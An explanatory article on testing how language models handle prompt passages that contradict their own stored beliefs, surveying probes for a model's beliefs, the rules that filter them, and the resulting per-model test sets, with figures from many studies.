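# Testing a language model with passages that contradict what it already believes

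## What these tests are and why each model needs its own

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts that writing well. A good deal of factual knowledge ends up in the weights as a by-product. For example, a model of reasonable size will most likely continue "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest" without looking it up.

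An answer can also come from the prompt, which is all the text the model receives when someone uses it, including the user's question and often documents supplied by the user or a search tool. The two sources can disagree. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example from football. A model whose training data stop before the summer of 2026 will have learned that Argentina are the men's world champions, but a user may open the prompt with the news that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final. The model should go with the prompt here. In other cases it should not, because the text in the prompt may be mistaken, or somebody may have planted it to mislead.

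A belief-based contradiction test measures what one particular model does in that position. The tester first asks the model a question closed-book, that is, with no document or search tool to help, and finds out which answer it gives stably. Then the tester puts a passage in the prompt that supports some incompatible answer, asks again, and scores the response. The model under test is the target model, and an answer that it gives stably from its weights alone is a parametric belief. ("Belief" is a working label. The method does not depend on whether models believe things in the way people do.)

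### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

The clash between prompt and weights is one of three kinds of "knowledge conflict". *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), introduced this division, and most later work has kept it.

**Context-memory conflict** is the kind just described, in which text in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Xu and colleagues name two main causes. Either the world has changed since the training data were collected, as in the football case, or the text is wrong, sometimes because an adversary wrote it.

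**Inter-context conflict** is a contradiction between two documents in the same prompt. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale et al., 2024) collects 253 such cases from Wikipedia. In one of them, a passage on the sinking of the Lusitania gives 761 survivors, while another gives 1,195 deaths among the 1,959 people aboard, which leaves 764 survivors. This conflict doesn't depend on what the model already knows about the ship.

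**Intra-memory conflict** occurs when a model gives different answers to the same question worded differently, even without a document. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this mainly to conflicting statements in the training data.

Contradiction tests are about the first kind, context-memory conflict, but the other two also affect how testers build them. If a model's answer changes with the wording of a question, it has no settled answer for a passage to contradict, so testers have to find and discard such questions. Inter-context conflict is a convenient source of test material. When two documents contradict each other, showing a model only one of them creates a context-memory conflict if the model already holds the answer in the other.

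The test results are most immediately useful to people who build systems that search for documents and have a model answer from them (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, ran unambiguous factual questions through Google Search and asked annotators to read up to ten results for each. For about 25% of the questions, the search results supported more than one answer, though that figure is rough because a single annotator judged each question. On those questions, at least one search result disagreed with whatever single answer the model held beforehand.

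Researchers who study honesty and deference want to know whether the model tells the user about the conflict. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models multiple-choice tests and found that only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict, although every prompt contained one.

Many people also use one model to grade another's answers, and the grader's own knowledge can affect the grade. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-4o marked an answer as incorrect for repeating a document's advice to put motor oil on a sore tooth. The advice is terrible, but GPT-4o's job was to compare the answer with a reference answer, which it matched.

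### Why a fixed test fails

Giving every model the same set of questions and passages causes a problem, which Sun and colleagues' running example illustrates. The question is what the most common occupation is among residents of Kodimunai, a coastal village in Tamil Nadu, India. In one passage, a significant number of the residents do jobs related to fishing, while in another, many of them work in fields like IT, medicine, education, engineering and trading.

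Suppose a tester gives the IT passage to three models. The first believes that the villagers mostly fish, so the passage contradicts its belief. The second already believes that they work in IT and trading, so the passage agrees with it. The third learned nothing about Kodimunai in training, so the passage is new information. If all three then answer "IT and trading", a fixed test gives them the same mark, even though the first model has given up a belief, the second has kept one, and the third has reported what it read.

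How much this matters depends on how far models differ in what they hold, and they differ a lot. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, put the same closed-book questions to eight models. On PopQA, a collection of some 14,000 questions about people, places and works, GPT-4 was right 50.8% of the time and wrong 48.7%, with almost no abstentions. ChatGPT was right on 44.6%, wrong on 44.4%, and answered "unknown" on the remaining 11.0%. Llama2-7B, a small open model, was right on 24.1% and wrong on everything else. (All of these models are old by now, and newer ones know more. The argument needs only the spread.)

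Suppose a fixed test on these questions used only passages that contradict the correct answer, and counted a correct answer as a sign that the model resisted the passage. GPT-4 could show resistance on about half of the items and Llama2-7B on about a quarter. On the rest, the model started with a different answer, either a firm one or a guess, so it would hardly ever give the correct one after reading the passage. Llama2-7B would therefore look more gullible even if both models held their beliefs equally strongly.

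Fouilhé and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment whose prompts first assert something false, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the fact. They used 31 models and added five other kinds of fact, including who wrote a given book. Smaller models almost never named the true author after a false statement, but this doesn't show that they deferred to the prompt. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters also scored 0% without the false statement, so they had no correct answer in memory for the prompt to override. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of capitals and official languages without the false statement, so those facts could test whether a model followed the prompt or its memory.

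A fixed test is also usually built on the assumption that the model starts out right and the passage is wrong. One question in Xie and colleagues asks who produced the film *The Cardinal*. The model's closed-book answer was Martin Ransohoff, but the producer was Otto Preminger, so the passage that contradicts this model is true. A tester who only writes false passages against true answers will not build this item, and might label the Preminger passage as the harmless control. Xie and colleagues deliberately kept such cases, reasoning that a wrong answer is stored in the weights just as a right one is.

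Whether it is good or bad for a model to follow the prompt also depends on what it answers closed-book. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models with the output of a software tool, such as a database look-up, in place of a passage. When the model's own answer was wrong and the tool was right, the four instruction-tuned models followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases. When the model was right and the tool was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 6.5% to 17.1%. An overall rate of tool-following combines the helpful and harmful cases, and nobody can separate them afterwards without a record of each model's closed-book answers.

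A fixed test can be repaired in more than one way. Varlamov and colleagues keep the same 542 questions and the same tool outputs for every model, and sort each item by whether that model's own answer was right. Luo and colleagues keep only the questions that all five of their models answer correctly at least 80% of the time. Every model sees the same items, which makes comparison easy, but only 86 of the 142 usable questions remained. Adding a sixth model could only shrink the set further. The remaining questions are also easy for all the models, and a case like *The Cardinal* can never be included.

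The remaining option is to give each model its own set. Xu and colleagues recommended a version of this in a 2024 note to their table of datasets, saying that testers should select the subset that matches the model being tested, since beliefs differ across models. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), which works with pictures as well as text, filters in this way. For instance, it keeps a pictured building only if the model first recognises the building and then recalls the fact in question. Sun and colleagues go further and use the target model's answer to determine which passage counts as the contradiction. The drawback is that the sets vary widely in size, from 177 questions for one model to 7,250 for another.

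### The procedure, with Kodimunai as the example

Let *q* be a question and *c*(*a*) a passage that supports the answer *a*. The pipeline that Sun and colleagues built runs as follows.

1. **Collect questions with rival answers.** Each *q* comes with at least two candidate answers and a passage for each. For Kodimunai the candidates are "fishing" and "IT, medicine, engineering, trading". Both passages go back to one paragraph of the village's Wikipedia article that carries an "inconsistent" tag, and paragraphs with such tags are what Hou and colleagues mined for WikiContradict, one of the two collections that Sun and colleagues draw on.

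2. **Probe the target model.** With no passage in the prompt, the tester shows the model *q* and one candidate answer and asks whether the answer is correct, yes or no. The tester does this for each candidate, in several wordings.

3. **Fix the held answer, *h*.** If the model accepts one candidate under every wording and rejects its rival, that candidate is *h*. Otherwise the question drops out of this model's set. A model that says yes to fishing *and* yes to IT will never meet the Kodimunai item again.

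4. **Fix the counter-answer, *k*.** This is a candidate that the model rejected. Now the passages get their labels: *c*(*h*) is the agreeing passage and *c*(*k*) the contradicting passage. For a model that holds "fishing", the IT passage is the contradiction. For a model that holds "IT", the same two texts swap roles, and nobody has to write a word.

5. **Make an edited passage, *e*.** A second model, the editor model, rewrites the material so that it supports some further answer that is at odds both with *h* and with ordinary knowledge of the world. (One of the four answer options for Kodimunai is aerospace engineering.) This gives a contradiction that is much harder to credit than *c*(*k*). Other projects do all their writing at this stage, by having a model compose a false passage from nothing or simply by swapping one name for another, which is entity substitution.

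6. **Score the response, *r*.** The target model gets *q*, an instruction, and one of the passages *c*(*h*), *c*(*k*) or *e*. The tester compares *r* with the answer that the instruction calls for.

The last clause of step 6 matters because the correct answer depends on the instruction. When the model that holds "fishing" is shown the IT passage, the correct choice is IT if it is told to answer only from the passage, and fishing if it is told to ignore the passage and answer from its own belief. Sun and colleagues use five kinds of task that differ in this way. When a task asks for the model's own belief, the answer key depends on the model, so two models can receive the same prompt, give the same answer, and get opposite marks.

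The agreeing passage *c*(*h*) is a control. A model sometimes gets a multiple-choice question wrong even when the passage agrees with its own belief, for example because it mishandles the answer format. The relevant figure is therefore the model's score with *c*(*h*) in the prompt minus its score with *c*(*k*) or *e* on the same set of questions. If the two scores are equal, the contradiction made no difference on average, even if both scores are low.

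The Kodimunai example shows how the test works, but its two passages don't quite contradict each other. Neither names the *most common* occupation. A village can have a significant number of people in fishing and many others in IT and trading, and these become competing answers only because of how the question is worded. A later sentence in the Wikipedia paragraph describes fishing as the village's only noticeable local industry, but that sentence is missing when the contradicting passage appears alone. If the instruction lets a model weigh the passage against its prior knowledge, and the model still answers "fishing" after reading about the IT workers, the answer may reflect its prior belief overriding the passage, or a correct reading that the passage does not settle the question.

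## Asking a model what it believes

Every step after step 2 depends on the probe. Suppose a tester records that a model holds "fishing" when it picked fishing at random. If the model then follows the IT passage, the tester counts a belief as overturned when the model had none. The opposite mistake is to discard a question to which the model has a settled answer, which shrinks the test set and may skew it. Testers have tried at least seven kinds of probe, and all of them make both mistakes to some degree. A probe also finds only answers to questions that somebody thought to ask, so the supply of questions limits the test from the start.

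### Where the questions come from

The largest supplies of questions come from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (*The Cardinal*, producer, Otto Preminger). PopQA, the collection that Xie and colleagues used, has a question template for each relation and fills in the subject. These questions take almost no work to produce, and counter-answers are easy to find because the tester can swap in another producer or another city. The method can't cover most explanations, or other beliefs that aren't a single relation between two named things.

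Many triples are unsuitable too. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) kept only the spouse, manufacturer, record label and author relations, because their answers are hard to guess and each question has a single right answer. In *PROOF* (Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues, 2026), an expert judged 14,932 pairings of a class of things with a property and marked 11,719 of them as irrelevant.

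A template also fixes the direction of the question, and models can often recall a fact in one direction only. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in both directions, for example where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Among the facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it. Fame matters more than direction. Gemini-3-Pro recalled 84.6% of the facts it could complete in context from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, but 63.3% from the least visited fifth. Obscure questions therefore yield fewer beliefs, even from a model that has stored the facts.

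Sun and colleagues draw on collections that document two answers to each question, and these answers can be explanations. In one of their examples, the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, may come from a boulder from an asteroid ejection or from the pull of Mars's gravity. But the test can only include beliefs that match a documented answer. A model that believes the people of Kodimunai mostly farm will reject both candidates and drop out, and a mistake peculiar to one model, like crediting *The Cardinal* to Martin Ransohoff, will never appear.

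Exam questions and other multiple-choice tests, like those that Luo and colleagues used, supply wrong options that can serve as counter-answers. But a model, like a student, works out many exam answers instead of remembering them. If it solves a sum, the result needn't be stored anywhere, and a passage with a different result contradicts a calculation that the model can redo. StrategyQA, the second collection in Xie and colleagues' study, has a milder form of this problem. Each of its true-or-false questions depends on several facts, so the tester can't tell which of them the model holds. A blind guess is also right half the time.

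Other testers start from documents. For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave GPT-4o web pages and had it write a question and answer about each. Every question therefore has a relevant passage, but a model may have no belief about the answer. One question asks for the year of a census that found 35 people in 8 families in Lukhi, a village in Iran. Wu and colleagues drew another 238 of the 1,294 questions from March 2024 news articles, to include questions that models could not properly answer without the article. A closed-book answer to one of these is usually a guess. A study of how models handle guesses can include such answers, but a test based on beliefs has to filter them out.

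### Yes or no for each candidate

For the yes/no check in step 2, Sun and colleagues print a prompt that tells the model it is an independent model with rich knowledge and must judge the candidate answer with only a yes or no. They used greedy decoding for every wording, so the model always outputs its most probable continuation. The tester gets back one word per candidate per wording.

The known weakness of asking a model whether an answer is correct is agreement bias, a tendency to confirm whatever the prompt proposes. A prompt that proposes "fishing" and asks whether this is correct reads like someone's claim. A model with this bias will accept it, and will also accept "IT" when a prompt proposes that instead. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which the bias grew with model size and with instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests. Because of this bias,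 they also require the model to reject the rival answer.

A model that knows nothing about the question can still meet that requirement by chance. Suppose it answers yes with probability *y*, whatever the candidate. It accepts the first candidate and rejects the second with probability *y*(1 − *y*), and does the reverse with the same probability, so it accepts exactly one of the two with probability 2*y*(1 − *y*). At *y* = 0.5, it passes half the pool. At *y* = 0.9, it passes only 18%, so the requirement screens out most of the uninformed answers from a model that usually says yes.

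It also screens out real beliefs. Suppose a model always accepts the answer it holds, but also accepts the rival answer 80% of the time because it tends to agree. Only 20% of its beliefs will pass, and the tester will conclude that the model believes very little.

Asking in several wordings makes it harder to pass by guessing. With three independent wordings, the coin-flipper must answer yes three times to one candidate and no three times to the other, which happens with probability 2 × (1/4)³, or about 3%. But real wordings are not independent. A model that leans towards whichever candidate looks more familiar will probably lean the same way under all three, and if its three answers always match, the pass rate is back at 50%. For the agreeable model with real beliefs, extra wordings can only lower the chance of passing, since it has to reject the rival three times.

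Sun and colleagues describe their sets as a conservative lower bound on what each model believes. That seems right for agreement bias, but a lower bound should contain no guesses, and this kind of filter can't rule them out.

Models can also be biased towards "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two options ("valid" or "void") and then as a yes/no question about the first option. On the English tasks, the models answered "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the second option, depending on the model. When the question became "do you disagree that...", "no" meant the opposite, but four of the five models still gave that answer more often than the neutral form would predict, so their bias was towards the word rather than towards disagreement. The German and Polish tasks showed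 no clear pattern. The models were judging a text in the prompt, not recalling facts, so it's unclear how far the result applies here. The filter is equally affected by a bias in either direction, since a model that knows nothing and answers "yes" only 10% of the time also passes 18% of the pool.

A more direct check is whether the model later gives the answer it confirmed. On Sun and colleagues' multiple-choice items that asked for the model's own belief and included an agreeing passage, GPT-5.2 chose the answer it had earlier confirmed in 89.2% of cases, Mistral-7B in about 63% and OLMo2-7B in about 56%. Some of those failures will be due to trouble with the format, but a "yes" from the small models still did not reliably predict their later answer.

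### A free answer with a background passage

Xie and colleagues introduced a probe in which the model answers a question closed-book, without candidate answers to choose from, and writes the background that supports its answer. Asked who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is, a model might answer "Demis Hassabis" and add a paragraph on how he founded and led the company. They treat the paragraph as the model's memory and the short answer as a conclusion drawn from it.

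This probe can find a mistake that nobody has documented, as it did with the Ransohoff answer. The paragraph the model writes also serves as a passage that agrees with its belief. Xie and colleagues show the model this paragraph as evidence and ask the question again. A model with a firm belief should repeat its answer, but on PopQA, Llama2-70B changed its answer in 2.3% of cases and Vicuna-33B in 16.6%.

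The probe misses anything that the model has stored but does not produce when asked. To separate storage from recall, Calderon and colleagues give the model the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, and count the fact as encoded if the model continues the text correctly. By this measure the strongest models, among them Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But when asked directly, without reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. The standard for recall is strict: each fact is tested with two phrasings in each direction, and the model must answer every question correctly most of the time.

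Letting the model reason before it answers recovers many of these facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models with reasoning switched on and off, without changing the weights. With reasoning on, the models reached correct answers that they almost never produced in a hundred attempts with it off, mostly on questions that need no working out. Part of the gain did not depend on the content of the reasoning. When the team replaced it with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, Gemini-2.5-Flash still improved from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of hard factual questions. Reasoning can also reduce accuracy, as final answers were more likely to be wrong when the model invented facts along the way.

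The probe and the later test need the same reasoning setting. If a tester probes the model with reasoning off and then shows it the passage with reasoning on, a changed answer may come from the reasoning rather than the passage.

The prompt used to probe the model's belief must also leave out the passage. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ask for the model's own answer as the second step of a prompt that already contains the retrieved text. They acknowledge that this answer isn't context-free. This method may help a model notice a conflict, but the passage could already have shifted the belief it is meant to contradict.

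Free text is also hard to grade, and the output format can affect which questions are usable. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), the grader could not use a Qwen model's free-text answers to 19 of 60 baseline questions. Requiring answers in JSON, a rigid data format, with a limit of 32 tokens (word fragments) produced malformed output and changed which questions were eligible.

A subtler difficulty with combining a short answer and a long one is that they may disagree. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) proposes a test for this, but counts two answers as aligned if both are right or both are wrong. In one example, the correct answer is 264 to 241 BCE, and a short answer of "264 to 243 BCE" and a long one with "264 to 241 AD" count as aligned because both are wrong. That makes sense for measuring knowledge, but a belief test has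 to treat them as two different answers, because a passage has to contradict the particular answer the model gave.

### Multiple choice

Giving the model a list of options solves the grading problem, because the model answers with a letter. Since the right answer is on the list, the probe also detects facts that the model recognises but can't recall. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions, which cause models so much trouble in free answers, were no harder than direct ones in this format.

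The drawback is that a model picks a letter whether or not it believes anything. *PROOF* includes 1,849 trap questions from which Chetvergov and colleagues removed the right answer, leaving "No correct option" as the correct choice. Ministral-3-14B was the second most accurate of the 18 models on ordinary questions, at 52.4%. It picked a false answer on 95.7% of the traps, even though "I don't know" was an option on every one. A tester who looked only at its letters would have recorded well over a thousand beliefs, many of which were probably just the options the model found least implausible.

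Models can also overuse an "I don't know" option. Qwen2.5-7B chose it so often that it scored 6.6% on the ordinary questions, below the 8.6% expected from random choice. Under Sun and colleagues' yes/no probe, which has no such option, the same model settled on an answer to 6,217 questions. The two question pools differ, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that a count of a model's beliefs depends heavily on how easily the model can decline to answer.

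The order of the options can also affect which one the model picks. Calderon and colleagues shuffle them so that over eight attempts the right answer appears twice in each of the four positions. With a single fixed order, you can't tell whether the model prefers an answer or prefers, say, option B.

Testers can also ask the same question in free-answer and multiple-choice form and check whether the answers agree, as Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) do in *Accurate but Not Humble*. GPT-5's two answers matched on 50 of 100 questions. On 21 they disagreed or the free answer was not among the options, and on 29 the multiple-choice prompt returned no answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned nothing usable in either format on any of its 500 questions, which the paper treats as the absence of a strong belief. But an empty result may mean only that the probe didn't work. Refusals or a formatting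 problem seem likelier here, since in the same study the model gave closed-book answers to 648 of 694 questions from another collection.

### Asking again, and asking differently

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the tester can't see how probable it was. If the tester instead samples tokens according to their probabilities and repeats the question many times, they can see whether the model answers "fishing" 95 times in 100 or only 40.

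Calderon and colleagues draw eight answers per question. *KScope* (2025) applies a series of statistical tests to such a sample. The first checks whether invalid answers are significantly common, and the second whether the valid ones differ from uniform guessing. If they do, further tests identify which answers stand out, and whether the model favours one or is divided between several. A yes/no probe might wrongly make a divided model look agreeable, because the model has good reason to accept both candidates.

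Repeating one prompt measures stability under that prompt only. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) turned off random sampling and varied the wording instead, using paraphrases that human annotators judged equivalent in 92% to 98% of cases. Across 13 models and four collections of factual and mathematical questions, average accuracy mostly changed by less than five points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. In the worst case, the grade for the original wording differed from the majority grade across all wordings on 23% of questions. That figure may understate the problem for a belief test, because a model that switches from one wrong answer to another is still graded incorrect.

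Chetvergov and colleagues kept the question the same and reworded the instructions around it. Concise wording lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by 26.5 points and raised Granite-3.3-8B's by 14.8 points.

Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of phrasing in any of 104 statistical tests. The two results can be reconciled because the 104 tests compare how scores are distributed over a whole set of questions under two phrasings. That distribution can stay the same while the scores of individual questions change, which is what Faghih and colleagues observed. A contradiction test is built question by question, so the item-level figure matters more for it. Phrasing is less of a concern when the aim is only to measure how much a model knows overall.

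### Asking whether the model stands by its answer

*Accurate but Not Humble* questions the model in two passes, using questions that normally require a web search. The model first answers closed-book with a short justification. It then sees its answer again and must state whether it stands by it. The second pass is meant to catch guesses.

On BrowseComp, a collection of very hard search questions, GPT-5 gave 1,223 answers and stood by 58 of them (5%). Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B, a small model built to direct other tools, gave 1,050 and stood by 955 (91%). Almost all of both models' answers were wrong. On MoNaCo, whose questions are easier, GPT-5 stood by 83% of its answers and Nemotron by about 90%. The question evidently affects whether GPT-5 stands by its answer but barely affects whether Nemotron does, even though about 30% of the MoNaCo answers Nemotron stood by were right, compared with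 fewer than 2% on BrowseComp.

Nemotron may actually hold 940 false beliefs about obscure matters, or it may just confirm whatever answer it is shown. The probe can't distinguish these possibilities because it is a yes/no question that never offers a competing answer. An easy control would be to show the model a different answer, present it as the model's own, and count how often the model confirms it.

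### Token probabilities

Instead of counting answers, a tester can read off how probable the model makes them. For an answer *a* made up of tokens *a*₁ to *aₙ*, the probability given question *q* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before:

*P*(*a* | *q*) = *P*(*a*₁ | *q*) × *P*(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) × … × *P*(*aₙ* | *q*, *a*₁, …, *aₙ*₋₁)

The result is a number on a continuous scale, which could show how strongly a model holds an answer as well as which one it holds. In all six subject areas of *ClashEval*, the less probable a model's own answer was, the more often it adopted the answer in the document.

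The probability a model gives an answer is an imperfect measure of its confidence. Chetvergov and colleagues found that the probability of the chosen option was often much higher than the share of such choices that were right. Multiplying token probabilities also gives longer answers lower scores, and it splits one belief among several wordings, such as "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses".

A variant avoids the last two problems by showing the model a candidate answer, asking whether it is correct, and reading the probability of the token "True". This is a graded version of the yes/no probe and has the same bias, as an example from *Inside-Out* shows. The question is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives Gemma 2 9B's scores, and the last column is for the probe described next.

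| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

When asked only the question, the model will answer "BMW". If asked about each of the six candidates in turn, it would accept four, including both makers, so Sun and colleagues' rule would exclude the question.

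### Reading the activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as input. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the text, in this case whether an answer is correct.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues used such probes to test whether models know more than they express. They drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the true answer wherever it hadn't come up. Then they scored every candidate in several ways. They paired each correct answer with each incorrect one, and measured knowledge of a question as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. The Volvo example has two correct and four incorrect candidates, which make eight pairs. The probability of writing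 the answer ranks three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranks five, and the activation probe ranks all eight.

Across all questions, the activation probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the best score based on output probabilities (57% more for Gemma and 14% more for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

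It is debatable how deeply this knowledge is hidden. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues define knowledge over all paraphrases of a question but tested only one wording to save computation. Faghih and colleagues found that models often get a question right in at least one wording after failing in others, and Calderon and colleagues suggest that a fact that looks hidden may surface in the right context. Similarly, in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), further training that rewarded a model's own rare correct answers made those answers reliable without supplying new facts. Such training can therefore change the answers a model holds, so testers should probe each new version again.

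The activation probe has a more basic limitation for a contradiction test. The researchers trained it on answers labelled correct or incorrect, so it predicts whether an answer is correct. It can't identify false beliefs, which are half the reason for giving each model its own test. If the model keeps answering "BMW" to the Volvo question, that is its held answer, whatever the activations contain.

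The activations could still explain why this model changes its answer after reading a passage. With a true passage about Volvo Buses, the model may be retrieving something it had already stored rather than giving up a belief under pressure from the text. A false passage, such as one that names Stellantis, would not help it retrieve anything in this way. If models turn out to accept true corrections more readily than false ones, hidden knowledge is one possible reason, and none of the probes that read only the model's text can rule it out.

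### The probes compared

Reading a model's activations costs much more than collecting one-word replies. Calderon and colleagues estimate that their full profile, with ten questions per fact and eight answers to each, costs about $500 for a frontier model. Since the cheap probes fail in different ways, running two of them usually reveals more than repeating one. For example, an open-ended question can produce a candidate answer, and yes/no questions about that candidate and a rival can then show whether the model really prefers it.

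| Probe | Cost per question | Access needed | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no on each candidate | One word per candidate and wording | Text output | Agreement bias removes real beliefs, and some guesses pass |
| Free answer with background | One paragraph, plus grading | Text output | Misses what the model recognises but can't recall |
| Multiple choice | One letter per ordering | Text output | Turns guesses into apparent beliefs |
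| Repeated sampling | Eight to 1,000 answers, plus grading | Text output with random sampling on | Shows stability under one wording only |
| Standing by an answer | Two short replies | Text output | Some models confirm nearly everything |
| Token probabilities | One short computation per candidate | Output probabilities | Overconfidence, and one belief split among spellings |
| Activations | Up to 1,000 graded answers, plus a labelled training set | The model's weights | Finds the true answer, not the held one |

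## Deciding which answers count as beliefs

After probing the model, the tester needs a rule for deciding which replies count as beliefs. A stricter rule usually accepts fewer guesses, but it also rejects more firmly held answers that the model happened not to repeat.

### How many repetitions are enough

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions. On 500 of them, the model gives its usual answer 95% of the time. On the other 500, it gives its usual answer 60% of the time, and the remaining 40% is spread across many other answers. The tester doesn't know which questions are in which group, so they ask each one three times and keep it if all three answers match.

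A firm question passes with probability 0.95³, or about 86%, and a wavering one with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. The tester therefore keeps about 429 firm questions and 108 wavering ones, so about a fifth of the supposed beliefs come from wavering questions.

If the tester asks these 537 questions once more, still without a passage, the model will depart from its recorded answer on 5% of the firm questions and 40% of the wavering ones. That is about 65 questions, or 12%. With a passage in the prompt, those changes would look like the passage's effect, so even a passage that the model ignored completely would seem to overturn 12% of its beliefs. (If the 40% all goes to one rival answer, three draws will sometimes record the rival as the belief, and the figure rises to about 15%.)

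More draws help, but it also matters how many mismatches the rule allows:

| Rule | Firm questions kept | Wavering questions kept | Answers that change on re-asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 match | 429 | 108 | 12% |
| 10 of 10 match | 299 | 3 | 5% |
| At least 9 of 10 match | 457 | 23 | 7% |
| At least 8 of 10 match | 494 | 84 | 10% |

Keeping only the questions that get the same answer in all ten draws removes nearly all the wavering questions, but it also removes 201 of the 500 firm ones, because even when a belief is firm, the model gives a different answer one time in twenty. Allowing one different answer in the ten restores most of those firm questions and admits only 20 more wavering ones. Whichever rule they choose, testers can ask the retained questions again without a passage and report how often the answers change as a baseline.

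All of this assumes independent draws, which repeated greedy decoding doesn't provide. A model that assigns 60% probability to "fishing" and 40% to "IT" will print "fishing" every time, so asking it ten times gives the same evidence as asking once. With greedy decoding, all 1,000 questions in the example would pass.

A tester using greedy decoding has to change the prompt to get a second piece of evidence. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) greedily decodes *k* paraphrases of a question and measures the share that give the most common answer. Since there is no sampling noise, any disagreement comes from the wording.

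The yes/no rule in Sun and colleagues' *Task Matters* is an all-or-nothing version of the same idea. It can't remove a weak preference that survives rephrasing, because a model that leans towards "yes" by 55 to 45 gives the same reply as one that is certain.

### Agreement between two formats

Another rule compares a free answer with a multiple-choice answer to the same question. *Accurate but Not Humble* sorts each question into one of four levels. At level 0, neither format returns an answer. At level 1, only the free format does. At level 2, the multiple-choice format returns an answer, but the free answer disagrees with it or isn't among the options. At level 3, both formats return the same answer, and only these questions are supposed to enter the tests with supplied passages.

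| Model | Questions | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 0 | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 0 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 0 | 56 | 22 | 22 |
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 13,667 | 107 | 12,412 | 339 | 809 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5's answers count as beliefs for about half of its questions, and Nemotron's for about 6%. Almost all of this difference comes from missing multiple-choice replies. For Nemotron, 91% of questions are at level 1, where there is no multiple-choice answer to compare. When both formats returned an answer, the two matched 70% of the time for each model (50 of 71 questions for GPT-5 and 809 of 1,148 for Nemotron). Nemotron may have declined to choose, or the software may have failed to read its choice, and the counts can't distinguish the two.

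Claude Sonnet 4.6's row is more likely the result of a failed probe than of a lack of strong beliefs, as the paper infers. The 500 questions come from collections that include questions as easy as naming the capital of the Kingdom of France, and the same model readily answered harder questions closed-book. Even on BrowseComp, it answered 543 of 1,266 questions.

A tester could settle this quickly by reading a few dozen raw replies, or by adding some questions that any current model can answer, such as what the capital of Hungary is. If the probe finds no beliefs on those questions either, the zero reflects a problem with the probe, and the tester should record the model's beliefs as unmeasured.

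Level 3 includes some consistent guesses, such as when a model picks the most famous name in each format. It also excludes some firm beliefs. A model that always credits *The Cardinal* to a producer who isn't among the options reaches only level 2, however often it repeats the name.

It is also unclear how strictly the project applied its own rule. It reports 13,010 two-passage conflict items for Nemotron and 125 for GPT-5. If these all come from level 3 questions, there are about 16 items per question for Nemotron but only 2.5 for GPT-5.

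### The same answer after reading its own background text

Xie and colleagues discard every answer that changes when the model rereads its own background paragraph. This removes 2.3% to 16.6% of answers on PopQA, depending on the model.

The problem with this step is that the paragraph supports the answer being tested. Xie and colleagues' main finding is that models readily adopt whatever answer a single coherent passage supports, even when it contradicts what they said before. A model that guessed "Martin Ransohoff" and then invented a paragraph about him could pass just by following it. A changed answer at this step is therefore good evidence that the belief is weak, but a model can easily keep its answer without firmly believing it.

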